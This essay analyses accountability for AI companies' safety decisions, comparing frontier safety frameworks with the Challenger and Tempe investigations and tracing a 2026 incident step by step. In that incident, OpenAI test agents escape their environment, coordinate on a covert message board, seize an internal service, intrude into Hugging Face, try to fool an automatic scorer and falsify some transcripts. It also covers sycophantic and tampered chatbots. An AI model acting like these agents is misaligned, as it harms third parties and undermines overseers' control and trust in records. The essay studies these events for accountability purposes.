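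Suppose a research lead at Anthropic discovered that a model in training could cause a catastrophe and that its safeguards were inadequate, but let training continue. In January 2026 this would have broken the company's public commitment, but in March it might not have, as long as a competitor was close behind and the company explained the risk in its next report. She might be just as much to blame in March, even without breaking the policy, because changing a company's policy doesn't change what a reasonable person owes to others.

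Smaller revisions also change who can be asked for an explanation. The Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report on 29 April 2026, so nobody can blame the trustees for not requesting one in March. Until 8 July, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to receive the unredacted report. Since then, Anthropic has been required to share it with only 200 employees, although the others get a version with few redactions. Leaving a key passage out of an employee's copy might therefore have been a breach in June but normal practice in August.

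It also matters who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on proposed changes, and the chief executive or his delegate decides. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore rewrite the framework that constrains him unless the board steps in.

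### Should companies be able to revise their promises?

Promises of this kind are often called if-then commitments. The company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability, or to stop until it has them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should publish such commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products.

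Karnofsky compares AI with nuclear power, where engineers can estimate the probability of a narrow set of accidents that damage the reactor core. AI has a much wider range of possible harms, and many involve systems that nobody has built yet, so there are no accident statistics. Equally mature methods for AI could take decades to develop. He thinks halting AI development for that long is unattractive and unrealistic, but he also doesn't want to leave AI without any rules in the meantime. A company can try out a rough commitment, and people can find its faults by using it.

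He therefore thinks critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually resolves the important open questions.

Some of Anthropic's revisions fit this picture well. It has twice rewritten its definition of when AI is dramatically speeding up AI research, after finding that the earlier wording was ambiguous or didn't capture what it meant. A company that couldn't revise its first definition would have to keep measuring the wrong thing.

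Critics object most to revisions that change what the company must do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, an engineer might have joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop, and she cannot recover the years she spent there. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called version 2 of OpenAI's framework clearly better than its predecessor but not "much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

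The comparison with products also has a weakness. Customers use a product every day and soon complain about its faults, but a promise to stop is tested only when stopping would be expensive, which is when the company has the strongest motive to decide that the promise was a mistake. A stopping rule for the five-stage project would offer little protection if the company could revise it at stage four.

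*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes a middle position. It concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

One way to judge a policy revision is by what the company knew about its models at the time. On a page that lists the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case about the risks of the model pursuing its own goals,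 and it had already published a report on sabotage risks without waiting for a crossing. That weakens the possible criticism that Anthropic changed the rule just before it would have begun to matter. An investigator would still have reason to ask for the internal discussions of the rewrite, but the sequence of events doesn't establish a motive.

Later events suggest that Anthropic can hold back without its old pledge. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that the training delay was proactive and did not follow a safety incident. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily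 on the choices of the people who build it. But without a pledge, outsiders will have no rule to cite if the company resumes too early.

### Whether anyone followed the rules

A framework shows who was supposed to make a decision, which is useful if someone later claims it wasn't theirs to make. Other evidence is needed to establish whether the people involved held the meeting, read the report or waited for approval.

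Some of what outsiders know about compliance comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic published a short list of times it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts and counting the best one. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations to six months.

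The late tests are trivial, but the missing techniques are potentially more serious because they make a test weaker. In both cases, the company found the lapse and judged how much it mattered. It changed the rule for the late tests and said it was now tracking gaps in technique. The company deserves credit for publishing the list, and its judgement may well have been right, but an outsider would need the test logs to check.

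Anthropic also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed a goal due in January 2027. The goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do the same. A specific goal with a date is easier to check than a promise to be careful, but Anthropic itself compared its method with the outsiders' work.

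The company now commits to hiring a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the officer approved a Risk Report in the right order and sent it to the board, but would not judge whether they should have approved it. OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations of its framework, but the framework includes no similar yearly outside check.

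An investigator looking into Astra can at least use OpenAI's rules to identify which documents to request. The company committed to recording the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasons. If it kept that commitment, there should be a dated record of any advice the group gave before the release, and perhaps before the restart on 28 August. If the group gave no advice on the release, that would not by itself prove a breach, because the framework lets the chief executive decide without the group's advice. An investigator could still ask him why he did.

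## What earlier failures revealed when their decisions were traced

An outside investigator can ask OpenAI's leaders why they restarted the large training run in August 2026, but the leaders don't have to answer. After two fatal accidents in the United States, investigators had the authority to obtain documents and question witnesses, and they traced decisions made months or years before anyone died. More recently, two AI companies investigated failures of their own chatbots and published explanations.

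### Challenger and the fault that became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, but hot gas escaped through it. The morning was much colder than at any earlier shuttle launch, and cold rubber is slow to fill a gap.

President Reagan appointed a commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, and ordered federal agencies to give it the information it needed. The commission interviewed more than 160 people and examined more than 122,000 pages of documents. It learned that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA the evening before not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged this advice on a conference call, and Thiokol's staff left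 the call to confer. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the other engineers a vote. Allan McDonald, who represented Thiokol at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice-president signed it instead.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reported that some documents that had looked like proof of misconduct, such as waivers of safety requirements, were part of a formal procedure that NASA's managers had followed. She had expected to find managers overriding engineers and breaking the rules to keep to a schedule. She could not compel anyone to talk, but she changed her mind after reading the commission's interviews and NASA's own paperwork in the National Archives.

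Vaughan found that the same sequence had repeated since 1981, when engineers first saw that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. Each time, they reported the damage as a possible danger, investigated it, concluded that the joint still had enough margin, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew and came back safely. The next time they saw similar damage, they expected it, and slightly worse damage didn't seem like much of a change. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In 1985 gas burned right through one ring and damaged its backup. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, but a manager waived it before each later flight.

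*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, emphasises that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the O-ring risk. But the knowledge was spread across many teams, and NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the argument on the conference call.

The engineers also argued their case badly. NASA expected numbers, and the engineers' charts showed a gas leak on a warm day as well as a cold one. The commission later made a stronger case from the same flight history by including the launches without O-ring damage. Heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

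The conference call still matters under Vaughan's explanation. The engineers who objected had accepted O-ring damage for years, yet they recognised that the cold was a new danger. The executive's remark about hats suggests he knew the engineering advice was inconvenient. The managers could have stopped the launch and are responsible for not doing so. Vaughan helps to explain why reversing the advice seemed acceptable to them. She also held NASA's leaders and the politicians who set its budgets responsible for the pressure to launch. The commission criticised managers at both organisations. Several of them retired or changed jobs, but nobody faced criminal charges.

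An AI developer's standards could drift in the same way. Suppose a model contacts a computer outside its test network, and the engineers find that it did no damage and approve the next training run. By the fourth such contact, they may have a form for it. Each approval would look reasonable by itself, so an investigator would need to read them in sequence to notice that the standard had changed.

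### Four decisions before the Tempe crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and can subpoena evidence. It spent 20 months investigating the Tempe crash, in which the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in March 2018. Uber ATG, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the investigation, and Uber ATG supplied the driving data. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

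| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software repeatedly changes its label for her, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software concludes that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |
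| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Kroll and colleagues point out that many accidents happen even though everything in a system works as intended, and here the software behaved as Uber ATG had designed it. Whenever the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber ATG's training staff did expect such crossings, since they taught operators to watch for jaywalkers.

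The one-second delay was meant to prevent the car from braking violently for hazards that weren't there. It sounds like the worst of the decisions, but removing it alone might not have helped much. The software allowed deceleration to increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Over 1.2 seconds, this would have reduced the car's speed by

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second,

or about 8 mph, so the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph. Recognising her earlier would have mattered more. When Uber ATG simulated the crash with software from six months later, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

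The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber ATG had arranged to switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. According to the NTSB, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory braking on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but an independent British test on a closed course also found that the car would avoid a dummy or slow down significantly. By December 2018, Uber ATG and Volvo had solved both technical problems. The reason for switching off the braking was real, but someone could have insisted on a solution before testing on public roads.

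With the factory braking off, safety depended heavily on the person in the driver's seat. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber ATG put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note anything unusual on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The change also removed someone who might have noticed Herzberg, or seen that the operator was looking at her phone.

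Uber ATG had a camera pointed at every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Over ten months they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, so the company knew about the problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the videos of Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the crash. The head of operations was also the safety manager, although he had no experience in safety management.

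Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It therefore listed her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber ATG's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The Board doesn't assign blame, but newspapers and courts may easily take "probable cause" to mean who is guilty.

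### One person in court

Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) reports that Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable". The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter to that office, Polk (2019) wrote that a thorough review had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, but recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

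She wrote this eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company. Uber had also settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Meyer (2019), so their claim never reached a trial where Uber's managers might have had to explain their decisions.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor saying she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

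This difference in treatment is hard to justify on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had watched the road, or if Uber ATG had left the factory braking on, so Vasquez and whoever decided to switch off the braking both score close to 1. Criminal liability also depends on duty and state of mind, and Polk may have had good reasons on those points. Without knowing her reasons, nobody outside her office can tell whether she found that Uber's managers had behaved reasonably or only that she couldn't prove a crime.

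*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system, which can happen to someone in Vasquez's position. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

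Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had time to brake, and she knew that the company banned phones. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but by the NTSB's estimate she didn't need to. However, research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber ATG had given her a job that people predictably do badly, then removed her colleague and rarely checked on her. She deserved some blame, but convicting only her meant that the people who had designed the job didn't have to answer for it in court.

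The case also shows how useful logs can be. Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while a television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. She pleaded guilty, so this account was never tested at trial. If it is true, an investigator should ask whether Uber expected operators to read messages while the car was moving.

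### How OpenAI explained a flattering chatbot

In the two AI cases, the company investigated itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

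OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training and more guardrails. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first post "relatively thin", was delighted with the second and compared it to a good post-mortem of a system outage.

OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several model changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Testing each change separately could not show their combined effect. Similarly, separate votes on each condition for a release can hide that every reviewer opposes it.

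Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had added a test for it to the release process. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update, and a week later said this had been "the wrong call".

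OpenAI acknowledges here that the failure involved a human decision as well as a technical bug, that the people who made the decision had a warning, and that it reviewed a model's behaviour less formally than the risks it tracked as safety issues. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good, and a worried tester can cite that promise next time.

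But in the post-mortem OpenAI wrote only that "we decided". An investigator would want to know who made the decision, whether the testers recommended a delay or only mentioned their unease, whether they could have appealed, and what the company stood to gain. In November 2025 Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* that users who tried the update had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI had mentioned usage patterns only as one of the things such trials measure. If people inside the company cared about daily use, that would help explain why favourable metrics outweighed the testers' doubts, although someone would still have had to make the decision.

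### Grok and the unnamed employee

Elon Musk's company xAI gives its chatbot Grok a system prompt, a set of standing instructions added to every conversation. In February 2025, users found that it included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

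On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. The next day xAI stated that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It violated the company's policies and bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

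Both explanations may be true, but even if one employee made each change, that doesn't explain why one employee could. If a person can change the prompt for millions of users at three in the morning without approval, the review process works only when employees choose to follow it. After February, xAI's managers knew that someone had changed the prompt without permission. Whoever was responsible for access to the prompt had about three months to prevent this from happening again, and the May statement does not identify that person or explain what they did in the meantime. Uber ATG had made a similar mistake when it relied on a phone ban but rarely checked compliance.

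Calling a change "unauthorised" also assumes that someone had the right to authorise it, and xAI did not say who. The company gave the exact time of the change, so it presumably had a log, which might also show whose account made the change and whether anyone approved it. Musk had often posted about the same subject, which led some people to suspect that the order came from the company's leadership. The public evidence doesn't show this, but xAI could have answered the suspicion better by letting an outsider examine the log.

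In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time xAI blamed an update to code outside the underlying model, not a rogue employee. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. So stopping unauthorised changes would not have been enough, because someone also needs to test a company's ordinary updates and have the authority to stop them.

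### Whether four cases can support a conclusion

These cases seem to suggest that independent investigators with legal powers find organisational causes that companies leave out of their own accounts.

| Case | Main investigator | Access | Time to report | Who faced consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Presidential commission | Order to federal agencies | About four months | Several managers lost or changed jobs |
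| Tempe | NTSB | Subpoena power and company data | 20 months | The operator |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Its own staff and records | One week | Nobody publicly |
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI | Its own staff and records | Under two days | Nobody publicly |

The independent investigations were also the ones that followed deaths, and they took much longer. Four cases are too few to tell whether they found more because they were independent or because they had more time and a more serious accident to explain. The cases are also not a fair sample, because they are famous failures, and people remember Challenger and Tempe partly because the investigators found so much. Every case began with a bad outcome, which makes outcome bias likely, and none is compared with similar decisions that turned out well, such as NASA's 24 earlier shuttle launches with the same basic joint as Challenger.

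Independent investigations do not always explain more about a failure than a company's own. After the Tempe crash, Uber ATG carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one, which recommended unannounced checks on operators and a proper safety management system. A company can therefore find organisational causes by commissioning a review, though Uber ATG did so after a death and while federal investigators were also examining the crash. OpenAI found faults in its own release process without any such pressure. Polk was independent and had access to the police evidence, but her letter explains less than OpenAI's post-mortem because she had to decide only whether to bring charges.

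Even an independent investigator may not identify the people responsible. The commission established which managers had reversed the advice on Challenger, while the NTSB attributed the decisions about the test car to Uber ATG as a whole.

The cases support the narrower claim that independent investigators can check what interested people tell them. The NTSB compared Vasquez's account with the tablet's data and with streaming records that the police had obtained. Vaughan could challenge the popular explanation of Challenger because the commission's interviews and documents were available to her ten years later. OpenAI's and xAI's accounts may be entirely accurate, but outsiders can't check them in the same way with the evidence the companies have published.

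To find out how much investigators' independence matters, researchers would need cases in which a company and outsiders investigated the same failure, as happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

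## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, traced decision by decision

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the agents' individual steps. But people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May, and someone had to decide how seriously to take each one.

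OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 26 August. The report dates some events to the minute but does not name any of the employees involved. The right-hand column of the table quotes OpenAI's words for whoever acted.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who acted, in OpenAI's words |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Staff notice disallowed activity by agents | "an internal team" |
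| 27 June | Staff advise that a test run need not stop | "the on-call response staff" |
| 5 July | Staff find a serious compromise of an internal service | "Incident responders" |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face peaks | Agents only |
| 19 July | An alert leads staff to stop the runs | "OpenAI incident responders" |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | "OpenAI" |
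| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly | "OpenAI" |

### The team that noticed in May

Around 26 May, the internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. It also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not explain what the team did next. The team may have told someone who dismissed the report, told someone who never passed it on, or told nobody. Different people would be responsible in each case.

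Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a United Nations panel, write that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This could explain why nobody raised a general alarm. But the team did not need to understand that significance to see that the agents had broken a rule, and it could have asked someone else to find out why.

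It is also unclear whether the team had the authority to stop a training run. If it did not, its main duty was to tell someone with that authority.

Doing nothing in May left a hole in the network and may also have affected the model. The agents that set up a new message board in July came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unauthorised internet access existed. OpenAI also found evidence that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended means, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Engineers can repair a network in a day or two, but removing a habit from a trained model is much harder. Each week of further training was therefore a staged commitment, although probably nobody thought of it that way.

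### The advice not to stop

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit security flaws. They found agents using a shared internal service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack computers, so an alert about such attacks can look like a sign that the test is working. The alert also concerned OpenAI's own network, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders saw a risk to another company. Still, they had found agents doing something outside their assigned task.

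The word "advised" suggests that someone else made the decision. If the manager of the evaluation received the advice and could have rejected it, she is answerable for accepting it. If nobody else considered the question, the on-call employee who gave the advice in effect made the decision alone. An investigator would need the ticket or the messages from that day to find out which happened.

Stopping the run would probably have limited the damage inside OpenAI. Agents had gained control of the shared service the day before and continued to use it until it failed on 4 July. But stopping the run might not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI launched new experiments on 8 July. To prevent those, the on-call staff would also have had to convince someone senior to postpone further tests because of the agents' behaviour. Failing to pass on the warning may therefore have mattered more than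 letting the run continue.

### Repaired on Sunday, running again on Tuesday

After the service failed, another alert on 5 July led responders to look more closely, and they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and preserved its storage, and OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online the next day. OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again.

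OpenAI removed a password that many agents had shared and blocked the routes it knew about, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But these software repairs did not address why agents under test had attacked the service, or what the same agents would do with a new version of it.

OpenAI says that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. Yet the company's responders had identified the board on 27 June, more than a week before the restart. The leaders who most needed this information either did not have it or did not recognise what it meant. NASA's most senior launch officials were in a similar position the night before Challenger's launch.

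OpenAI does not say whether these leaders were executives or managers in the security team. If they were managers, it is unclear what the executives knew. It also does not say whether the responders on 5 July had read the notes from June, or whether any of the same people were involved both times. If so, someone should ask those people why they did not mention the board; if not, the company should ask why its procedure did not show the responders the earlier ticket.

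The restart is the human decision that most clearly contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, because the July agents could not have attacked anyone if OpenAI had not launched them. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, anyone who could have blocked the restart on their own has a degree of responsibility of 1. Their degree of blame depends on what they knew, so it would be much lower for a leader who had never heard of the message board than for one who had.

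Possibly no one decided to resume the evaluations. OpenAI wrote only that they "resumed", and researchers may simply have restarted their jobs once the service was working. In that case the omission was OpenAI's, because it had apparently not made anyone responsible for deciding whether testing should continue after agents under test had taken control of an internal system.

### Eight days in which nobody noticed

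More groups of agents started on 10 and 11 July, while the activity was under way. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed anything wrong, partly because of earlier decisions about how to run the tests.

OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards during these evaluations so that the results would show what the models could do. That is a good reason to turn off a filter that blocks dangerous actions, but a weaker reason to go without a monitor that only raises an alarm. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its products on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Someone had decided, perhaps long before July, that the tests could go ahead without that system.

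Someone also chose the agents' tasks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI lists impossible tasks among the causes of the agents' behaviour, and that the experts who built ExploitGym had already speculated that a few might be impossible. She also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions its researchers gave the agents, which would help to show what the staff had asked for and ruled out.

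Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, activity in OpenAI's own systems set off the alert that led it to discover what had happened. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and contacted the company.

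OpenAI's staff acted quickly once they found the evidence. They told the victim the same day, and the company informed the public a day later. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. But the agents' worst actions had ended a week before OpenAI knew about them, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

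### What the outside reviewers were asked

OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A UN panel of 40 experts later reviewed the evidence.

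| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | April to July | 7–13 July | May to July |
| Main evidence | Its own logs and staff | Over a thousand transcripts, conversations with staff | Both companies' disclosures, the METR and Redwood review, other research |
| Human decisions | Dates and teams, no names | Outside the scope | Kinds of safeguard that failed |

The most important limit of the METR and Redwood review is that it covered only what the agents did and why. It excluded the incidents during training in May and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. As a result, almost everything the public knows about the decisions in May, June and early July comes from the company that made them.

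Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. Shortly before the review, METR itself had described a much larger investigation. It wanted outside researchers to interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data, and thought this could take weeks or months. The reviewers had some of that access but far less time.

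OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review, and the reviewers accepted some of its suggestions about structure, emphasis and tone. That is a surprising amount of influence for the subject of an investigation. But the reviewers took no payment from OpenAI, and they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This statement protects readers from misleading omissions, though readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement of what was important.

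The reviewers were open about these terms. They called the investigation brief in its title, explained that they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and did not vouch for its claims. Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR said from the start that the investigation would not be a comprehensive search for root causes. The reviewers did not claim to have independently confirmed OpenAI's timeline.

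Wijk and colleagues were still independent enough to reach a different conclusion from OpenAI's. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Both had access to transcripts from the same incident. This is a small piece of evidence that outsiders can correct a company's account even when the company sets the terms.

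The reviewers also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsification they saw was small, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people. But an on-call engineer who reads a transcript before deciding whether to stop a run may be reading something the agent has altered. An investigator who later asks what the engineer could have known should rely more on records the agents could not reach, and some of OpenAI's internal logs may not meet that test.

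### What the UN panel could add

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its brief on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". Like the 9/11 commission's sentences, this one does not identify who overlooked them. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a more specific passage from the brief, listing failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. An investigator could use this list to decide which teams to question.

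*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on the two companies' disclosures, the METR and Redwood review, and other research. Its agreement with OpenAI about the dates therefore does not independently confirm them. The panel set the incident in a wider context, concluding that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could control more capable ones. It also described options from fields such as aviation but did not recommend any.

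Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. These ties are a reason to check the panel's reasoning, but they do not show that it made a mistake.

### How much could they have known?

Readers of OpenAI's timeline know how the events ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time and leaves readers prone to the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. The on-call staff on 27 June did not know that agents would enter another company's systems two weeks later.

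One way to reduce this bias is to ask what stopping would have cost. If stopping a run costs C and would prevent a harm of size H that has probability p, it is worthwhile when

p > C/H.

Suppose the delay would have done 1 unit of harm and an attack on another company would have done 100. The staff should have stopped the run if they thought there was more than a 1 per cent chance that stopping it would prevent an attack. Stopping a test run has small downsides compared with most decisions at an AI company, because researchers can usually start the run again.

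But the staff may have seen many similar alerts. If 200 arrive in a month and only one is serious, each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being serious, and a sensible person who knew nothing else would let the run continue. OpenAI has not published how many alerts of this kind its staff received, or how many turned out to be harmless. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can be very confident that the advice was unreasonable.

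It is harder to argue that the general danger was unforeseeable. According to The Decoder, METR had published a report in May 2026 on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI had provided its most capable internal models for the study. The on-call staff may not have read the report, but the people who wrote their instructions could have been expected to.

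Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging a decision by how people made it. They would ask whether those people disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty, answered any warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic. By this standard, the advice of 27 June could be defensible if the staff wrote down what they had seen and why they thought it was safe to continue, but much less so if they had known about the disallowed internet access in May and ignored it.

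The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI had confirmed that agents under test had taken control of an internal system and kept using it for days. Before launching more agents, even a leader who knew nothing about the message board could have asked why the earlier ones had done this. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is fair about May and June, but by 5 July OpenAI could already see that something serious had happened.

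The evidence does not establish that the three missed signals in six weeks were a case of Vaughan's normalization of deviance. At NASA, many of the same people accepted slightly worse damage each time, whereas at OpenAI different groups may each have seen one signal and never heard about the others. The first problem would call for outsiders who can challenge a team's habits, and the second for better ways to share information.

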